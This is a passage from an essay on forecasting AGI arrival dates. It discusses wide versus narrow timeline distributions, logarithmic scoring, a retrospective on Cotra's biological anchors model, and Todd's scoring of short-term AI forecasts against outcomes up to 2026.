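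Ord warned officials against picking whichever date in the range suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, which may not happen until AI is already transforming the world. He also defended slow projects. A book may take five years to have any effect, but he gave transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value.

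One respondent accepted the case for breadth but argued that most people should still prepare for early arrival, when fewer people will have worked on the problem and each person's work will count for more. This respondent gave a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, and said that deferring to other experts barely changed these estimates. Another objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as AI that could take over the world or that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable, are different events that people could argue about for years. Ord answered that choosing a precise milestone would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to estimate how long before or after it the important changes would come.

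Other readers worried that ordinary people can't use a distribution. Ord suggested telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording leaves out the later dates, but it is much better than a single year.

Ord's argument from disagreement is strongest when the experts have seen the same evidence and are forecasting the same event. If one forecast gives a later date because it is three years old, or because it concerns the full automation of labour, the forecaster should update or convert it before treating the difference as uncertainty. A mixture of forecasts made in 2023, for instance, still assigns some probability to 2024 and 2025. Anyone who thinks the milestone hasn't arrived needs to remove that probability and rescale the rest.

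A wide range of dates is justified when it comes from specific doubts that the evidence can't yet settle. For example, nobody knows whether each doubling of the time horizon will be 5 or 15 percent faster than the last, so a forecast that depends on this figure should include the dates that both values imply.

But a very wide forecast can be confident about the near future. As Lifland points out, "extreme uncertainty" could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years. That puts only 1 percent on the next decade, which is a bold claim when many people building AI expect AGI within a few years.

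A wide forecast also discards information if it doesn't change with new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models, one with a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and the other with 10 percent, for a combined forecast of 35 percent. Then a new result comes out that was three times as likely under the first model as under the second. The weights should become 75 and 25 percent, which raises the forecast to about 48 percent. A forecaster who stays at 35 percent because the experts still disagree has ignored the result.

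## Checking combined forecasts against what happened

Anyone can test a forecast's robustness before AGI arrives, but testing its accuracy means comparing it with events, which is unusually hard for an arrival date. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can count how often it arrived in years to which a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance. It may not have arrived yet, and when somebody announces that it has, others will call the announcement premature, as Legg did in September 2026.

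Naming a judge in advance is one way to deal with the disputed definition. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The question will have a clear answer, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

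### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score rewards a forecaster for having given a high probability to what actually happened:

*score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)*

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster loses one point, called a bit, for each halving of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects to lose 0.88 bits by saying so, and 1.10 bits by saying 90 percent.

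The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so scoring rival models is the same calculation as revising the weights in a hyperprior. Suppose one model gave a 97 percent chance of no AGI by a given year and another gave 80 percent. If the year passes without AGI, their penalties are 0.04 and 0.32 bits. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.80, or about 1.2, in favour of the first model, so someone who trusted them equally should now weight them 55 to 45. This change is small, given that the second model's probability of AGI was nearly seven times the first's.

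The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' scores would be far larger if AGI arrived. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters will score 0.12 bits better than the experts if he hasn't affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and 3.2 bits worse if he has. Until AGI arrives, whoever predicted the latest date also scores best. Someone certain that AGI will never come has a perfect score until it arrives, when the score becomes infinitely bad.

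People who don't want to wait for a forecast's outcome can score predictions that come due sooner, check a model's inputs one by one, or try the method on older technologies. They can also see whether a forecaster's revisions keep moving in the same direction.

### Trying the method on older technologies

Davidson proposed testing the elapsed-time method on what people in the 1920s expected of future technology. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though it would need little mathematics. A historian would list the ambitious goals that scientific fields were pursuing around 1920, apply the method to each, and count how many had been achieved a century later.

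With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the formula gives each goal a 25 percent chance of being achieved within 100 years. If the list had 40 goals, about ten should have been achieved in that time. If the goals were independent, anything from five to fifteen would be unsurprising. A total of 25 would suggest that the first-trial probability was much too low.

Making the list is the hard part. It would have to come from documents of the period, because people remember the goals that somebody reached and forget the others. The tester would also have to choose the first-trial probability using only what people knew in 1920, which is difficult for someone who knows how nuclear power turned out. Even a good result would support only the prior, since the test leaves out capability trends and everything else that forecasters now add to the prior.

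### Biological anchors, six years on

Cotra's 2020 model is a good case for checking inputs separately because it multiplies several growth rates that others have since measured. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why the model's central date now looks about 20 years too late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's later model, which added AI's effect on its own development to Cotra's approach. Crox compared that model's growth rates with Epoch AI's data and projections, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

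The table shows yearly growth. The first row is approximate because it is the published totals divided by the other factors.

| Input | Expected | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and computation per dollar, combined | 2.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | Left out | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| **Effective compute** | **3.6-fold** | **10.7-fold** |

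Cotra's forecasts of computing prices and training spending were fairly accurate. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which means that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year. Epoch AI has measured a yearly increase of between 1.35 and 1.6 times. Cotra also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million, so Cotra's spending forecast was, if anything, a little high.

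*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' 2022 answers. Early chip data were closer to Cotra's figure for computation per dollar than to the superforecasters', though both were wrong.

Leaving out the length of training runs was a mistake. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. This growth can't continue for long, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and developers will reach that limit around 2027. A forecaster who extends the 10.7-fold growth into the 2030s could therefore predict too much growth, unless developers compensate by adding chips faster.

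Algorithmic progress was by far the largest error. Suppose transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020, and growth is constant. At the expected 3.6-fold a year, the wait is about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7-fold, it ends in 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress gives 2033, while correcting everything except algorithmic progress gives 2038. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because the model's spending growth slows.)

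Cotra had said that this component had received the least research. The main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Cotra reasoned that researchers could directly optimise for a narrow test but not for a transformative system that didn't exist yet, and that such a system might need progress on several separate problems.

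That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. A 16-month halving time is growth of 1.7-fold a year, which would have brought the example's 2042 date forward only to 2038. Later research showed that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching a 2012 image recogniser was an easy task with few improvements left to find, and it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

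The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist mainly suspected the price of computation and, secondarily, algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered important growth rates as single values instead of ranges. Both criticisms look right. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in early 2026.

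#### Objections to this diagnosis

The most basic objection is that nobody yet knows whether Cotra's forecast was off by 20 years. Alexander compares the 2020 forecast with measured inputs, which is fair, but also with the dates people now expect. If AGI arrives in 2045, the newer forecasts will have been less accurate than Cotra's.

Comparing medians also makes the error look larger than a proper scoring rule would. Cotra's model gave a 17 percent chance that training a transformative system would be affordable by 2036. If such a system arrives by then, a rival forecast of 40 percent will beat the model by only 1.2 bits, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The rival would clearly win, but by a margin that sounds much less dramatic than "20 years".

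The recalculation changed the estimate of the computation required as well as the growth rates. Alexander reports that putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model moves AGI to 2030. But Crox found that the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which cut the computation required for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The second change mattered at least as much as the first, but the 2.5 percent was a rough guess that could have been anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. So the amount of computation required, which the biological comparisons were meant to estimate, may matter more than an explanation based on one input suggests.

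The threefold figure for algorithmic progress is also less reliable than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. One tracks the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Another tracks the price of using openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The estimates cover different quantities, and none directly measures how fast the requirement for a transformative system is falling.

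Yudkowsky had objected that progress would come from new methods that no such model could foresee. Around 2024, developers began letting AI systems use far more computation to reason before answering, and time horizons started growing faster. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the model's error. Others see it as the kind of development Yudkowsky meant, and point out that GPT-5 probably used only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Both readings are defensible, because nobody said beforehand how large a surprise would count as support for Yudkowsky's objection.

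A more troubling possibility is that the conclusion shaped the inputs. If Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, Cotra might have changed another number to make the date seem reasonable. Other inputs could shift the date substantially. Cotra's 2022 update moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040 through several changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. On the other hand, Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, and it found similar or slightly slower rates. Even an unbiased forecaster probably could not have arrived at threefold from that evidence.

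### Eighteen months of shorter forecasts

Todd scored forecasts that came due much sooner. He compared what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 with what had been expected by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
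|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Mostly less than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Less than Todd, on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Reached 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
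| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading companies | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 7% by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

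Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent only in 2030. He gives two reasons for predicting slower progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12.

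Forecasters underestimated some things, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

#### Which questions get scored

The timing of Todd's exercise may exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated progress. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's $225 billion, for example, may still prove too optimistic. This hardly matters for the maths results, which are so far above the forecasts, but a fair count of which forecasts were too low has to wait for the deadlines.

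The questions are also a narrow selection. People write forecasting questions about tests that AI has started to make progress on, and most of the questions here were about mathematics, coding or revenue. They also cover a single period of rapid AI progress. One underlying surprise can therefore produce many apparent misses.

Multiplying likelihood ratios from related questions can be misleading, as the 2022 tournament shows. Four of its questions concerned AI's results on mathematics, general knowledge, reading and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent to what happened, and experts gave 21.4, 25, 43.5 and 8.6 percent. The product of the four likelihood ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, or six bits. But language models improved faster than expected in all four areas for much the same reasons, so a forecaster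 who has counted the first surprise should use much smaller ratios for the other three.

Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and they were wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts would have looked like much better forecasters than superforecasters if the contest had covered only AI, and worse ones if it had covered only climate technology.

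AI forecasters did better in a different survey. Epoch AI analysed predictions from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting human-level AI soon, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 40 percent on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7, and 1.1 on a set of AI research tasks, where the score was 1.13. They were too low on computer use (60 percent predicted, 72.6 actual) and cybersecurity (62 against 82), and too high on a test of software repairs (88 against 80.9). So people who followed AI closely could predict test scores a year ahead quite well, at least when they had a recent score to start from.

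The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They were too low partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The bolder forecasters tripled the old figure, but even tripling the true one gives only about $19 billion.

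#### From test scores to arrival dates

So far, there is little sign that accuracy in forecasting AI test scores helps to identify good forecasts of AGI. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The group that expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

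Two forecasters can agree that AI will score 90 percent on a test next year and still expect AGI at different dates, because they disagree about what the score means. One thinks the remaining steps to AGI are small, while the other thinks the test leaves out most of what makes human work difficult. We can't tell from a score of 90 percent which of them is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result in its tournament, where accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those estimates are about danger rather than arrival dates, but like forecasts of arrival dates, they depend on long chains of judgement that short-term questions barely test.

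Todd's results are therefore good evidence that many people underestimated how fast AI would improve on measurable tasks. They support an earlier date for AGI to the extent that those tasks resemble what AGI has to do. Someone who already expected a score of 94 percent on FrontierMath this year and still forecast AGI for 2045 has no reason to change that date because of the score.

### Revisions that keep going the same way

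A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they expect next year's AI systems to raise their probability of AGI by 2036, on average, they should already raise it now.

The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance by 2036, including 1 percent for next year. They should be 99 percent sure of ending next year with a forecast of 9.1 percent. The remaining 1 percent chance of a jump to 100 percent keeps the average at 10 percent. Medians can also drift later as years pass without AGI.

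However, forecasters should give at most a 1/*x* chance that their probability for an event will ever grow to *x* times its current value. For example, someone who gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036 should think it at most 25 percent likely that their estimate will ever reach 32 percent. If they privately think it will probably reach 32 percent within a few years, their current estimate is too low.

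Cotra's forecasts have moved a long way by this standard. The 2020 model gave about a 5 percent chance of transformative AI by 2028, and a later forecast gave about 25 percent, though for an easier milestone. Someone who fully trusted the model should have given such a fivefold rise at most a 20 percent chance. Cotra never trusted it that much, and a single unlikely revision could be chance. Still, the rise fits the evidence that an input to the model was wrong.

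Several revisions in the same direction can also come from sensible caution. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the fast trend would last. Suppose a forecaster in that position thought the trend had a 50 percent chance of lasting, and gave AGI by some date a 40 percent chance if it lasted and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. The combined forecast would be 25 percent. If the trend did last, each new result would push the forecast up towards 40 percent. The forecaster would look like somebody who keeps underestimating AI, although even a careful forecaster had a 50 percent chance of having to make these upward revisions.

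Looking at many forecasters helps only if they are responding to different news. Since 2020, expert forecasts overall have moved from the middle of the century towards the 2030s, but much of that movement reflects the same few years of unexpectedly capable language models. It would be more worrying if forecasters kept revising by similar amounts after results they had predicted.

Repeated reversals in a forecast can also be a sign of inconsistency. A consistent forecaster should give, in advance, less than a 0.5 percent chance that their probability will rise from 20 to 30 percent and fall back ten times. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but a single reversal is weak evidence of a problem.

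### Combined forecasts against single strands

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether combining strands of evidence produces more accurate arrival dates than using the best strand alone. The nearest comparison is from the 2022 tournament, which combined different people's forecasts rather than strands of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended each quantity's current trend.

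That is good evidence for pooling people's forecasts and against neglecting trends. It doesn't show that a trend alone is enough to forecast AGI. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or rare events, which suit simple rules, and all of them were due to resolve within about three years. Forecasting AGI from a trend alone would also require a measured series that ends at AGI, and no one has one.

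The biological anchors model allows a rougher comparison between a mixture and one of its parts. According to Alexander, keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network that learns from hours or days of experience barely changes the model's dates, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. He isn't sure whether this shows that the averaging worked or that Cotra was lucky. The weights on the hypotheses can't explain much of the error, since putting all the weight on that middle hypothesis would have left the dates about as late.

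Averaging across the hypotheses couldn't have corrected the forecast of algorithmic progress, because they all used nearly the same one. Pooling forecasters' estimates also can't correct an error when all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction. On FrontierMath, most of the panel forecast less than Todd's 32 percent and the result was 94 percent, so no weighting of those forecasts could have come close.

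The retrospective is therefore mostly a test of Cotra's inputs. It gives some support to multiplying growth rates together, because the same structure produces much earlier dates once the inputs are corrected. It can't show whether a joint judgement would have been more accurate than updating on each strand separately, or whether a geometric mean would have been more accurate than an arithmetic one, because nobody made those alternative forecasts in 2020.

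A fair comparison would give several groups the same evidence on the same day. One group would extend a single trend, another would add strands of evidence in stages, and a third would judge all the evidence together. Each group would forecast dozens of milestones with agreed definitions, some in AI and some in slower fields, and the organisers would score the forecasts with the logarithmic rule. The results would still concern nearer and simpler events than AGI, but they would show whether differences in accuracy came from the method.
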